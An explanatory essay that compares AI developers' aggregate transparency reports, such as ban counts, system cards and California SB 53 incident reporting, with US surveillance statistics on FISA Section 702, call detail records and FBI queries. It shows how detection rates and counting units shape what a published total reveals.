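# Aggregate transparency reports by AI developers, compared with surveillance transparency reports

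## What these reports contain and how a published number is produced

An aggregate report gives totals over a period instead of describing individual events. Governments publish such reports about secret surveillance, where they will not discuss single operations. Technology companies publish them too, partly because describing each case could expose the users involved. AI developers have more recently begun publishing totals of the accounts they ban and, increasingly, counts of incidents involving their models. Most readers want to know whether something is going wrong that they cannot see for themselves. How much a total can help them depends on how the publisher produced it.

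### Reports on surveillance

In the United States, the main report comes from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the country's intelligence agencies. ODNI began the series in June 2014, a year before Congress first required it. The thirteenth edition, ODNI's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026), appeared in April 2026 and covers 2025. Section 1873 of *Title 50* of the U.S. Code now requires the Director to publish each April the number of court orders under several surveillance powers, with "good faith" estimates of how many targets those orders covered and how often agencies searched the results for information about Americans. It also requires the administrative office of the federal courts to report separately each year on applications granted, modified and denied. ODNI adds explanations of its counting methods that the statute does not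 require.

Much of the ODNI report concerns Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA). Under the older parts of that act, a judge must find probable cause about each target. Under Section 702, the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence certify broad categories of intelligence, such as counterterrorism, and a special court reviews the certifications and the agencies' procedures once a year. The agencies then pick the targets themselves. ODNI estimates that there were 349,823 targets in 2025. Every target must be a foreigner whom the agency reasonably believes to be abroad, but when an American writes to a target, the agency collects that message too.

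Analysts can later search the stored messages with an American's name, telephone number or email address. This is called a U.S. person query, a term that also covers permanent residents and American companies. A query gathers no new data. The agencies' rules generally allow queries that are reasonably likely to retrieve foreign intelligence, so most of the searches in a published count may be lawful. Privacy advocates object that no judge approves them. Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, reports that a warrant requirement is one of their long-standing aims in the current fight over renewal. The law expired in June 2026, though existing court orders let collection continue until 17 March 2027.

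Companies that receive government demands for data publish their own totals. *Foundation Model Transparency Reports* (Bommasani, Klyman et al., 2024) traces the practice to Google, which disclosed more than 1,200 requests from 36 jurisdictions in 2010. Six companies published such reports in 2012. After Edward Snowden's 2013 disclosures about the National Security Agency, the number rose to more than 60 by 2015.

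American law allows but does not require companies to include national security demands in these reports, and it limits how precise the figures can be. Section 1874 of Title 50 of the U.S. Code offers four formats. To report court orders separately from national security letters (demands for records that the FBI issues without a judge), a company must give each figure in bands at least 500 wide, starting from zero. To use bands of 100, it must combine all types of demands into one total and wait a year before publishing it. The government can agree to a different arrangement. In the widest format, a company that received no letters and one that received 900 would both report "0–999".

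### Reports by AI developers

Company transparency reports first covered government demands and later also covered how companies enforce their own rules. The online marketplace Etsy published the first report on rule enforcement in 2015, and social media platforms now routinely report on it. AI developers publish similar statistics, which total their actions against users who break their rules. Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, publishes half-yearly numbers of banned accounts, appeals, successful appeals, and reports of child sexual abuse material. It banned 11.4 million accounts from January to June 2026. Anthropic says it publishes these figures to support public dialogue about safety. The European Union's Digital Services Act separately requires a report from Anthropic, but only for certain features of its Claude.ai service.

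A system card is a document that a developer publishes with a model to describe the model's tests, risks and safeguards. Developers began issuing system cards voluntarily, but a 2025 California law, SB 53, has since made much of their content compulsory. The law (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) applies to "frontier developers", who train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. They must publish a transparency report when they release a new model. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the role of outside evaluators. A system card that contains all this meets these requirements. The developer may redact passages for limited reasons, including trade secrets and public safety, but must then describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those reasons allow.

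Developers such as Anthropic also publish risk reports, in which they argue for a conclusion about how much risk their models pose at a given date. SB 53 does not require a public document of that kind, but large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of the risk from models they use internally, by default every three months. System cards and risk reports are not strictly aggregate reports, because they don't give totals for a period. They belong in the comparison because outsiders read them for the same purpose, and because the developer also decides what to include in them.

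Counts of safety incidents are the newest form. A safety incident is an event involving an AI system that a law or a developer defines as serious enough to report. California's SB 53 gives a frontier developer 15 days from discovery to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and 24 hours to alert a suitable authority if lives are in imminent danger. The public cannot obtain the individual reports under the state's public records law. From 1 January 2027, the office, rather than the developers, must produce an annual report with "anonymized and aggregated information" about the incidents it has reviewed.

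*Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026) lists New York and Illinois as the other states with laws on frontier-model transparency and incident reporting. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes a Californian design in which developers choose their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and public bodies check it. The system for checking is still being developed. In November 2026, the Governor of California announced recommendations for wider incident reporting and compulsory independent testing, but these are not yet law (*Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

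In 2024, Bommasani and colleagues proposed that developers of foundation models (large models trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks) publish regular transparency reports, deliberately modelled on those of social media platforms. They thought the platforms did some things well, such as putting the information in one predictable place and explaining its context. But each platform chose its own metrics, which let it report what made it look good. Platforms also often left their methods of calculation unclear and rarely gave outsiders enough access to check the results. The proposal set 100 indicators for every developer to report, so that developers would not choose their own metrics, but it is harder for a list of indicators to give outsiders the access they need to check results.

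Two years later, Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* reviewed what 13 organisations publish about the effects of their models. The public had more information than ever about how people use AI, but still did not know how often harms and serious incidents occurred.

### From an event to a published total

That gap can persist even when developers publish plenty of numbers, and the reason lies in how a total comes about. Some amount of activity takes place. A part of it breaks a rule. The developer notices a part of that, and a part of what it notices fits the definition of a reportable event. Finally the developer groups the remaining events into whatever it has decided to count. As a formula:

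R = N × p × d × c / g

- **R** is the published total.
- **N** is the amount of activity in the period, for instance all conversations with a model. It is the denominator, the figure against which a reader would want to compare the count.
- **p** is the share of that activity that breaks the rule.
- **d** is the detection rate, the share of actual violations that the developer notices.
- **c** is the share of detected violations that meets the reporting definition. Anthropic may warn, suspend or ban a user who breaks its rules, and only the bans enter a total of banned accounts.
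- **g** is the average number of reportable events in each counting unit, the thing that adds one to the total. If the unit is an account, g is the number of reportable conversations per banned account.

Suppose a hypothetical developer's users hold 100 million conversations in six months. In case A, 0.01% of the conversations break the rules and the developer detects half of those. In case B, 0.1% break the rules and it detects 5% of those. In both cases, the developer bans every account with a detected violation, and each banned account has five detected violations.

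| | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations (N) | 100 million | 100 million |
| Share that break the rules (p) | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| Actual violations | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Detection rate (d) | 50% | 5% |
| Detected violations, all reportable (c = 1) | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Events per account (g) | 5 | 5 |
| **Banned accounts in the report (R)** | **1,000** | **1,000** |
| Violations that nobody noticed | 5,000 | 95,000 |

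Case B has ten times as many violations as case A, but the report is identical. Publishing the denominator, N, would not help, because it is the same in both cases. To find the number of actual violations, a reader has to rearrange the formula to N × p = R × g / (d × c), and the accuracy of the result depends on the reader's guess at d. If d is 50%, the 1,000 bans imply 10,000 violations; if d is 5%, they imply 100,000. Developers can count their own bans exactly, but to learn the detection rate they need an independent way to find the violations their filters missed, and the ban total does not show whether they have done this.

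The formula also leaves out false alarms. Suppose the filters wrongly flag one innocent conversation in 20,000, or about 5,000 in 100 million. If each mistake leads to a ban on a separate account, the developer in case A would report about 6,000 bans, covering 5,000 innocent users and 1,000 guilty ones. Successful appeals give some idea of the size of this error, but they miss wrongly banned users who don't appeal.

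Surveillance totals fit the same chain, except that p becomes the share of acts that are of the kind the statute requires to be counted, lawful or not. ODNI illustrates its method with six searches of message contents that use three American identifiers between them. The published figure would be three, because the unit is the search term, so g is two. The choice of unit can change a total by much more. In Google's 2010 report, Brazil had made 398 requests for the removal of over 19,000 items, and both numbers accurately count the same demands. Congress could set c to zero for an entire agency, and until 2024 the statute exempted the FBI's searches from the compulsory count.

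Year-to-year changes are no easier to interpret than single totals. R may double because of more users, worse behaviour, better filters, a wider definition or a smaller unit, and these call for different reactions. ODNI attributes changes in its figures to many causes, including operational priorities, world events and technical capabilities, and says it often cannot reveal which ones applied.

### How much a report should change a reader's mind

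A test from probability theory makes it possible to compare such reports: how much likelier is this report if there is a problem than if there is none? Written out, the likelihood ratio is

L = P(this report, given a problem) / P(this report, given no problem)

where P stands for probability. The reader multiplies the odds they gave to a problem beforehand by L, and the result is the odds they should give it now. Say a reader starts with a one in five chance that a developer has a serious misuse problem, which is odds of 1 to 4. A report with L = 8 raises the odds to 8 to 4, or a chance of about 67%. One with L = 1/8 lowers them to 1 to 32, about 3%. With L = 1 the chance stays at one in five, however long and detailed the report may be.

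If case B is the problem, case A is its absence, and these are the only two possibilities, then the figure of 1,000 bans is equally likely under both and L is exactly one. A large problem can plausibly occur with a low detection rate. A new kind of misuse can spread widely because existing filters do not recognise it.

A report like this can still reassure people. It gives an exact number, which is evidence that somebody at the company looks for violations and acts on them, and readers easily take this as evidence that the violations are under control. The report gives them no basis for that conclusion, because a developer in case B would have published the same page. To justify reassurance, a report needs an L well below one, which means that a developer with a problem would have had trouble producing it honestly.

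L can be close to one even when everything in the report is true. The legal bands for national security demands are designed to have this effect, because a company must print "0–999" whether it receives no letters or hundreds. Free choice of metrics can have the same effect, because a publisher that selects its own figures has an incentive to choose ones that look respectable in both good years and bad.

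Now suppose outside testers had measured the invented developer's detection rate and published a result of 50%. A developer with violations in 0.1% of conversations would then report about 10,000 banned accounts. The same total of 1,000 bans as before would be very hard to reconcile with a problem of that size, so L would fall close to zero and the reader could reasonably relax.

Some aggregate figures pass the test without any such help. Bommasani and colleagues note that in the first round of reports under the Digital Services Act, the social network X disclosed that it had more than 2,000 content moderators whose primary language was English, but at most two for each of several other languages, including Dutch, Italian and Polish. A platform that moderated Dutch and Italian posts carefully could conceivably report such numbers if it relied on translation or software, but a platform that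 neglected those posts would be much more likely to. X disclosed these figures because European law required platforms to break down their moderation staff by language.

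## Orders, targets and records in surveillance statistics

### Business-records orders before 2013

Before 2013, the public could follow the US government's secret demands for business records mainly through one count a year, the number of applications the Department of Justice reported to Congress each spring. Title V of FISA authorizes these demands. After the Patriot Act expanded it in 2001, the government could ask the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which sits in secret, to order a company to hand over "any tangible thing" relevant to certain investigations. The department reported that the court approved 43 applications in 2006 and made substantive changes to four of the proposed orders. For 2012, the department reported 212 applications. The court denied none of them and modified 200.

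A few of these orders covered a large share of the country's telephone calls. From May 2006 the court let the National Security Agency (NSA) collect, in bulk, telephone companies' records of who called whom, when and for how long, and it renewed this permission about every 90 days. Four renewals a year would make up only 2% of the applications in 2012, yet the programme took in billions of records a day, according to *ODNI transparency report nerding* by the New York Times reporter Savage. The public learned about the programme in June 2013, when newspapers published documents that Edward Snowden had leaked.

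The letters could be accurate and still not reveal the programme, because an order for one suspect's hotel bills and an order for a phone company's entire call log each added one to the count. In the chain formula, the factor g is the number of events in each counting unit. Here it ranged from a few records per order to billions, and readers could not tell which orders were large. A total of 212 was about as likely with bulk collection as without it.

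The Federation of American Scientists, in *FISA Surveillance Applications Rose Slightly in 2012*, called the letters "only minimally informative". The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), in *They're Watching*, pointed to a 900% rise in business-records requests since 2009. Its alarm was reasonable, but the rise must have come from uses of the power other than the bulk programme, which was already running in 2009 and needed only about four applications a year.

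The letters reported that judges modified 9% of the proposed orders in 2006 and 94% in 2012. The court's handling of these applications had evidently changed, but the Department gave only the number of modifications and did not describe them. Denials were even harder to interpret. Fung (2013), in *Every Secret Court Order for Your Data, Since the Patriot Act*, counted only 11 across all FISA applications since the start of the war on terror, which could mean that the court was lenient or that the government prepared its applications well.

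Members of the House intelligence and judiciary committees received a separate Department of Justice report, *The Attorney General's Annual Report on Access to Certain Business Records* (2012), which was marked secret and not available to the public.

### Section 702 orders and targets

ODNI now has to publish the estimated number of targets next to the number of orders. Section 702 has more than 100,000 times as many targets as orders.

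| Section 702 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court orders | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Estimated targets | 268,590 | 291,824 | 349,823 |

One of the three orders in 2025 was a denial. On 20 February the court rejected a new certification for intelligence on drug trafficking because the NSA's and CIA's procedures did not specify a stricter standard for information about Americans. The government amended the procedures, and the court approved them on 9 April. The other order, issued on 18 March, renewed the certifications on terrorism, weapons proliferation and foreign governments. ODNI gives the date and outcome of each decision, which is more useful to readers than the count alone.

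Orders tripled between 2023 and 2025, while targets rose by 30%. A reader with only the order count would overestimate the programme's growth and not know its size. The number of targets has also risen steeply over the longer term. It was 106,469 in 2016, according to Just Security's *The Intel Community's Annual Transparency Report Raises More Questions Than It Answers*, a commentary on the 2017 figures. Just Security asked whether the growing total included foreign activists, journalists and business people as well as terrorists and spies. A count of targets doesn't show this because it doesn't break down who they are.

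Each target starts as a selector, such as an email address or a telephone number. The agency must explain in writing why it believes the selector's user is a foreigner abroad who is likely to have foreign intelligence. It then "tasks" the selector, which starts collection. ODNI counts each selector as a separate target until an agency has information linking several to the same user.

Suppose an agency monitors two email addresses and a phone number without knowing that one man uses all three. ODNI counts three targets. When an analyst makes the connection, the count falls to one, although the agency is still collecting the same messages. The count can also understate the number of people involved, because ODNI's definition of a target includes organisations and foreign powers, which may have many members. The count excludes Americans who write to a target.

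The administrative office of the federal courts and ODNI publish different numbers of orders for the same decisions. The office's part of the statute concerns what the government submitted to the court, so the office counts each certification as a separate order. It counts the order of 18 March as three, while ODNI counts it once because the court issued one order.

ODNI has also changed which orders it counts. Its *Statistical Transparency Report Regarding the Use of National Security Authorities* (2019) counted only orders that granted an application. The report for 2025 also counts denials, although ODNI states there that the counting methodology "does not change". Under the older rule, the total for 2025 would be two.

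Surveillance can accurately be reported as falling or rising over the same period, depending on whether orders or targets are counted. For surveillance that requires probable cause, the number of orders the court issued fell 18%, from 1,437 in 2017 to 1,184 in 2018, while the estimated number of targets rose 37%, from 1,337 to 1,833. One order can cover several targets, and one target can need several orders because each renewal counts as a new order.

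### Call detail records

The USA FREEDOM Act of 2015 replaced the bulk collection of phone records with a targeted system. The government had to show the court a reasonable suspicion that a particular phone number was connected to international terrorism. Phone companies then supplied records of that number's contacts with other numbers (the first hop) and of those numbers' contacts (the second hop). Each call detail record contained the phone numbers, time and duration, but no content, names or locations.

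ODNI illustrates how it counts call records with a suspect whose phone, A, is in contact with phones B and C, each of which is in contact with two more. Each of the six connected pairs of phones makes 500 calls. Every call can produce two records, one for each side, so the total is 6 × 500 × 2 = 6,000 records.

| Counting unit | Total in ODNI's example |
|---|---|
| Orders | 1 |
| Targets | 1 |
| Unique phone numbers | 7 |
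| Call detail records | 6,000 |

The 2015 law told ODNI to estimate the number of "unique identifiers", which in this example means the seven phone numbers. NSA did not yet have the technical means to separate them out. ODNI published the number of records instead, with duplicates included. These are the actual figures:

| | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orders | 40 | 40 | 14 |
| Estimated targets | 42 | 40 | 11 |
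| Call detail records | 151 million | 534 million | 434 million |
| Records per target | 3.6 million | 13.4 million | 39.5 million |

Even the 2016 figure of 151 million records surprised many readers. In *What Is the "Right" Number of Call Detail Records for 42 Targets*, Chesney (2017) tried to work out whether it was plausible. A target who makes or receives five calls a day on each of two phones has 3,650 calls a year. Chesney first estimated about a billion records for 42 targets. After readers pointed out mistakes, Chesney revised the estimate, assuming that each target had about 1,800 contacts with 3,650 calls each. That gives 6.6 million records per target and 276 million altogether. Chesney concluded that the reported figure was roughly what one should have expected.

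The result depends heavily on the assumption of 1,800 contacts, and few people phone that many different numbers in a year. With 200 contacts, the same calculation gives only 31 million records. But Savage pointed out that phone companies also supplied old billing records, possibly going back years. Five years of calls by the same 200 contacts would bring the total to 153 million, almost exactly the published figure. The record count therefore fits very different assumptions about how many people the programme reached.

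Duplicates made the number of records even harder to interpret. When an AT&T customer called a Verizon customer, both companies could send a record of the call. An exchange of ten text messages could produce ten records, or twenty if the two people used different carriers. A suspect's call to a garage or restaurant might bring in the records of thousands of its other customers, although Savage presumed that NSA screened out the most commonly called numbers.

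In May 2018 ODNI reported that the number of records had more than tripled in a year, with no increase in orders or targets. Volz (2018), in *Spy agency NSA triples collection of U.S. phone records*, reported that privacy advocates had begun to ask questions. ODNI's chief civil liberties officer, Alex Joel, denied that NSA had reinterpreted its legal powers. In an interview that Portside republished, he suggested several possible causes, including a change in how much old data phone companies kept.

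Just Security argued that duplicates could not account for a threefold increase. This is right if the rate of duplication stayed about the same. Duplicates alone could explain the rise only if the average call appeared more than three times as often in the data as it had the year before. Just Security also asked why NSA was still not counting unique identifiers, which the law required it to do. That count would have shown whether the programme was reaching more people or only collecting more records about the same people.

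On 23 May 2018, less than three weeks after the report appeared, NSA began deleting every call detail record it had acquired under the new system since 2015. It announced the deletion on 28 June. NSA said its analysts had noticed irregularities in the phone companies' data earlier that year. It had no authority to receive some of the records and could not separate them from the rest. The two-hop rule could multiply such mistakes. The privacy lawyer Greg Nojeim told FCW, a technology news outlet, that one bad record on the first hop could bring in a huge number of bad records on the second.

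The NSA's deletion covered more than 600 million records, according to the ACLU's *New Documents Reveal NSA Improperly Collected Americans' Call Records Yet Again*. Documents the ACLU obtained through a lawsuit showed that the NSA collected records improperly in November 2017 and again in February 2018.

The record count was only partly responsible for exposing these problems. NSA says its own analysts discovered them, and ODNI's account of the deletion does not link the irregularities to the jump in 2017. The total also did not show that any records were unlawful. But the rise from 151 million to 534 million records gave outsiders a reason to ask about the programme, which a steady 40 orders a year would not have done. ODNI published the record count because the 2015 law had required some measure of how much the government collected.

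When the deletion began, NSA started using a method that could count unique identifiers. It found more than 19 million phone numbers in the records it received between 23 May and the end of 2018. Dividing the 434 million records by that number would not give a true average per phone number, because the records cover the whole year. The new count still gave a much better idea of the programme's reach. There were 14 court orders and an estimated 11 targets, but the programme had collected data about millions of phones. Some of the numbers were foreign or belonged to businesses that used them for marketing.

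The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog, used these figures in its review of the programme. In a statement published with the report, the board's chairman reasoned that most of the 19 million numbers probably belonged to second-hop contacts, who had no direct link to a suspect. The programme had ended by the time the report appeared. The Director of National Intelligence told senators in August 2019 that NSA had suspended it and deleted the data, and the legal authority expired in March 2020.

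ODNI still publishes the number of unique identifiers for other business-records orders. The court issued eight such orders in 2024 and three in 2025, but the number of unique identifiers rose from 63,260 to 268,369. In 2023, six orders had produced only 5,421. The number of orders alone would suggest that use of the power shrank by more than half from 2024 to 2025. ODNI notes that targets differ greatly in how many identifiers they use, but it does not explain the 2025 increase. If the Department of Justice had published the number of unique identifiers in 2012, the bulk phone programme would have pushed the total into the millions, and readers could not have mistaken the 212 applications for 212 ordinary investigations.

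A count in an additional unit can also be wrong, and outsiders may have no way to notice. For 2016, the FBI mixed up the identifiers from business records with those from devices that log the numbers a phone contacts. As a result, ODNI published 81,035 for business records when the correct figure was 125,354. Chesney used the wrong figure to estimate that each of the 88 targets had been in touch with at least 900 others. The correct figure gives about 1,400. ODNI later disclosed the mistake, but either figure would have seemed equally plausible when Chesney was writing.

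### Unmasked identities

One event can account for most of a change in a total. When NSA sends an intelligence report to other agencies, it usually replaces an American's name with a phrase such as "a U.S. person". Officials who receive the report can ask for the name, and if NSA agrees, it "unmasks" the identity for them. NSA unmasked 31,330 identities from Section 702 reports in 2023, 12,873 in 2024 and 24,487 in 2025.

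ODNI attributes the 2025 increase to a single report about foreign hackers trying to break into U.S. critical infrastructure. It gives the same reason for the high total in 2023. A U.S. person can be a company, so a list of a hacking campaign's intended victims might contain thousands of identities.

Without that explanation, readers could easily have suspected that the 90% rise in unmasking in 2025 reflected political spying. The year began during a presidential transition, when agencies must meet extra requirements before they unmask members of the incoming president's team.

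Other counts changed less. The number of NSA reports that contained masked identities fell from 2,807 to 2,423. Requests for identities rose by about 12%, from 12,613 to 14,174, but that figure covers all intelligence agencies and legal powers, and one agency's data for 2025 were still missing. A single request can cover many identities, so one very large report hardly affects the number of requests.

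ODNI does not publish how many identities the hacking report contained. If all other unmasking had stayed level, that report would account for the whole increase of 11,614, which was nearly half the year's total. Readers have to take ODNI's explanation on trust, and in another year secrecy might prevent ODNI from giving one. Readers could judge an increase better if ODNI also published the largest number of identities from any one report.

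### Reporting bands and an AI developer's own figures

Companies can report national security demands only in bands set by law, the lowest of which starts at zero. A company that reports in bands of 500 and receives no demands one year and 400 the next must publish "0–499" both times, but an increase from 499 to 500 would move it into the next band. The published bands are therefore an unreliable guide to how much the number of demands changed.

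When a company reports the lowest band, "0–499", customers learn that the government made fewer than 500 demands, but not whether it made any at all.

AI developers hold an unusually revealing kind of data, since people ask chatbots about their health, work and relationships. Anthropic publishes half-yearly figures on government requests for its users' data. These cover July to December 2025:

| Type of request | Requests | Accounts | Requests where Anthropic provided data |
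|---|---|---|---|
| Content | 2 | 8 | 2 |
| Non-content | 20 | 55 | 7 |
| Emergency | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Preservation | 7 | 29 | Not applicable |

Content requests, such as search warrants, cover what users wrote or Claude answered. Non-content requests cover names, email addresses and other account information. A preservation request only obliges Anthropic to keep data while the agency seeks the legal authority to obtain it.

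Anthropic reports both requests and accounts, which shows that each content request covered an average of four accounts, but it does not report how many conversations it handed over. A person may have used an account for one evening or for years, so eight accounts could hold a few dozen conversations or many thousands. Phone surveillance had the same gap, with 40 targets and 534 million records. Anthropic's figures show no sign of collection on that scale, but the number of conversations would be the natural measure for detecting it.

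Anthropic reports national security demands separately. For 2024, it reports between 0 and 99 demands, targeting between 0 and 99 accounts. These figures make it very unlikely that the government openly targeted thousands of Anthropic's users individually. They are weaker evidence about how much data the demands covered, because they count only the targeted accounts. Under the two-hop rule, a single targeted phone number could lead a phone company to hand over records about a great many others. Nothing suggests that Anthropic has received such a demand, but the range for targeted accounts would not necessarily reveal one.

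### The government's reasons for its units

Officials most often cite secrecy as the reason for withholding figures. For example, monthly figures for individual FISA powers remain classified. The call-records system began operating at the end of November 2015, so December was the only full month of data for that year. ODNI therefore gave those figures to Congress in a classified annex and left them out of the public report.

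There is a good argument for some imprecision in company reports, because a foreign spy could use an exact figure from a small email provider to work out whether investigators had found a particular account. National totals carry much less of this risk, and ODNI publishes some of them exactly, such as the 10,235 national security letters that the FBI issued in 2018. Before 2013, the Department of Justice also gave exact counts of business-records applications, but these did not reveal the bulk programme because they counted applications rather than records.

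ODNI also wants to avoid counting the same person repeatedly. Its *Statistical Transparency Report Regarding Use of National Security Authorities* (2018) counts four applications to watch one person as one target. This is sensible because a long investigation of one person, with several renewals, would otherwise look like surveillance of several people.

For national security letters, however, ODNI counts the letters and the separate requests inside them, but not people. It explains that suspects may open accounts under false names, so the FBI often cannot tell whether three accounts have one owner or three. The FBI also built its systems around what Congress asked for, which did not include the number of people. Despite these difficulties, the Department of Justice has produced a partial count. According to the Federation of American Scientists, it reported 15,229 requests about 6,223 different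 Americans for 2012, excluding requests that sought only subscriber information.

The rule for Section 702 targets has a different purpose. ODNI counts unlinked selectors separately to reduce the risk of understating how many people the agencies target. This makes the government's total look larger, which is a good reason to believe the rule isn't meant to hide the programme's scale. Readers can treat 349,823 as a rough upper limit on the number of individual targets, except that a target can also be a group.

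In its report for 2017, ODNI counted call records instead of phone numbers because, it said, the government lacked the technical ability to isolate unique identifiers. NSA had a working method for doing so by 23 May 2018, less than three weeks after the report came out.

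## How FBI searches were counted, recounted and missed

### The first published total

ODNI published a substitute for the phone-records figure Congress had asked for. But the FBI's U.S. person queries were exempt from the compulsory count, and the law required no public figure for them until April 2024, even though the FBI made far more of them than other agencies did. In 2022 the FBI used 119,383 search terms that identified Americans, while the NSA, the CIA and the National Counterterrorism Center used 4,684 between them.

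ODNI declassified the FBI's figures despite the exemption, beginning with the total for 2021, which was about 3.4 million searches. By then the FBI had resisted calls to disclose its figures for years, according to Just Security's *The Truth Behind Section 702 Query Statistics*. The article presents the case of the Brennan Center, a legal institute that wants the FBI to need a judge's approval for such searches.

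The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026) lists 3,171,012 FBI queries in the first half of 2021 and 223,041 in the second. Almost all the queries in the first half came from several large batch searches by one employee, who was looking for possible American victims of Russian hackers who were trying to break into critical infrastructure. The FBI's batch tool lets an employee run many searches at once if a single justification covers them all.

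Readers could not have worked this out from the total, because 10,000 agents making 340 searches each would have produced the same number. They had good reason to want to know, because the FBI has searched for protesters, journalists, members of Congress and 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign, according to the Brennan Center's *FISA Section 702* (2026). A batch of 19,000 searches would have made up 0.6% of the total for 2021, too little for an outsider to notice. The same batch would have more than tripled the 2025 total of 7,413.

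### From searches to search terms

For its 2022 figures, the FBI switched from counting searches to counting unique search terms. In ODNI's example, the address "johndoe@XYZprovider" adds one to the year's total, no matter how often FBI staff search for it or which employees and databases are involved. Under the old rule, an agent who searched for the address once on each of 250 working days would have added 250.

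Just Security places the switch a year later, between a total of around 200,000 and the 57,094 reported for 2023. ODNI is the better authority on the date because it publishes the series. The two accounts are consistent if the FBI made around 200,000 searches in 2022 with 119,383 different terms. In that case, agents used each term 1.7 times on average, and the switch alone lowered the 2022 total by about 40%.

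Just Security describes the new figure as an approximation of the number of Americans the FBI searched for, but the approximation is loose. ODNI notes that one person might have ten search terms, including a name, a passport number, a phone number and several email addresses. A term can also belong to a company or identify a piece of infrastructure.

Batch searches can also inflate the total. If one term in a batch of 50 identifies an American, the FBI's systems count all 50 as U.S. person queries. The FBI does this partly so that its stricter rules for searches about Americans, such as requiring a written justification, apply to the whole batch. Readers cannot correct for the inflation because ODNI does not publish how many terms in these batches belonged to foreigners.

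Other agencies count searches differently. NSA counts the terms it has approved for searches of message contents, including some that no analyst uses. For searches of metadata alone (who contacted whom, and when), it counts each search, so a phone number that analysts look up 15 times adds 15. NSA's 8,328 metadata searches in 2025 therefore can't be compared with the FBI's 7,413 terms to determine which agency searched for Americans more often.

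### Why the total fell

| Counting year (December to November) | Published total | Counting unit |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | About 3.4 million | Search |
| 2022 | 119,383 | Unique term |
| 2023 | 57,094 | Unique term |
| 2024 | 5,518 | Unique term |
| 2025 | 7,413 | Unique term |

In the summer of 2021, the FBI began requiring agents to opt in to searching Section 702 data. Until then, their searches of FBI systems had included that data unless they opted out. In June of that year, the FBI also began requiring a lawyer's approval for batches of 100 or more search terms.

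Staff at the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board write that queries dropped by 93% after the opt-in rule took effect. They acknowledge in a footnote that the batch rule and the one user's searches also contributed to the drop. Those searches might account for all of it. If the batches about Russian hacking made up 95% of the first-half total, about 159,000 other searches remain, which is fewer than the 223,041 in the second half. Other searches would therefore have increased after the reform. The staff attribute the first-half total "almost entirely" to the batches but do not give a percentage.

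A comparison with searches for foreigners could have helped isolate the effect of the opt-in rule, because the one user's batches were about American victims. The FBI told the board that it could not reconstruct the data because it had shut down a critical system and lost staff.

From 2022 to 2024 the total fell by another 95%. The switch to unique terms cannot explain this drop, because the FBI used the same unit throughout. The FBI did not lose access to much data either. It received information from about 3.2% of Section 702 targets in 2022 and 3.67% in 2024.

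Supporters of the current system credit the Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act (RISAA), which became law on 20 April 2024. RISAA ended the FBI's exemption from public reporting. It also requires a supervisor or lawyer to approve almost every U.S. person query in advance and the Department of Justice to audit each query within 180 days.

The dates suggest that the act was not the main cause. The FBI's counting year runs from December to November because of a court order, so 141 days of the 2024 year had passed when the act became law. At the previous year's average rate, the FBI would have used about 22,000 terms by then. It used only 5,518 in the whole year. Even if it had used all of them before the act, its rate would already have fallen by three-quarters.

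The FBI's own rule changes in 2023 are a more likely cause. In June the bureau introduced escalating penalties for improper searches. In September it began requiring a lawyer's approval for batch searches of any size and a written justification before every U.S. person query. Congress later wrote these requirements into RISAA.

Neither the FBI nor the Department of Justice has systematically studied why queries have fallen since 2023. The department suggested to the board that a long form and the wait for a lawyer may discourage agents, and that some fear discipline for simple mistakes. FBI employees told the department's inspector general that "audit fatigue" had made some colleagues less willing to search Section 702 data. These accounts are anecdotal, but the board's staff took them seriously because an agent who skips a justified search might miss a threat.

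The department also passed on anecdotal evidence that some agents read through stored messages by hand instead of searching them. Unlike a search, this does not add to the published total. The board's staff note that reading by hand could be very inefficient. It could also be worse for privacy, because an agent who reads everything a foreign target sent and received sees the messages of every American who wrote to the target, not just those linked to one American's address.

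### The increase in 2025

The total rose by 34% in 2025, which ODNI describes as a slight increase. Searches for criminal court cases account for part of the increase. RISAA bans most FBI searches whose only purpose is to find evidence of a crime, but it allows those that a court case requires, for instance because prosecutors must disclose evidence that could help a defendant. The FBI made 113 of these court-related searches in 2024 and 1,081 in 2025. That rise of 968 is about half of the overall increase of 1,895, but the true share may be smaller because the FBI counts repeated terms every time in this figure and only once in the main total.

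The FBI runs most of these evidence searches in batches. It ran 673 queries in batches in 2024 and 3,486 in 2025. Some of the additional queries may therefore be searches for foreigners that the FBI counted because they were in the same batch as a search for an American.

The FBI searched for more terms in 2025, but the share of its queries that found any data fell from 38% to 28%, according to the government fact sheet *Section 702 by the Numbers* (2026). That works out to about 2,100 successful queries in each year.

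RISAA also made the FBI report the purpose of its queries. In 2025, the FBI used 786 query terms mainly to protect the American concerned, and 3,934 that identified targets or subjects of its investigations. More than a third of the total falls into neither group, partly because the FBI began tracking purposes only in January 2025, a month after the counting year started.

The FBI requires special approval for searches about political, religious and media organisations and their prominent members, a small category that grew much faster than the total. It made 227 of these sensitive queries in 2024 and 839 in 2025. The FBI told the board that it had not formally studied the reasons, but suggested that agents had a greater operational need for such searches and had become more familiar with the rules. This figure is more useful than the total to readers worried about political surveillance,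 although the FBI does not publish whom it searched for.

### Searches with the participants filter

The published totals left out searches that agents made with a filter on the results. One of the FBI's main systems had included this "participants filter", also known as the advanced filter function, since 2014. Department of Justice officials noticed it during a review of a field office in August 2024.

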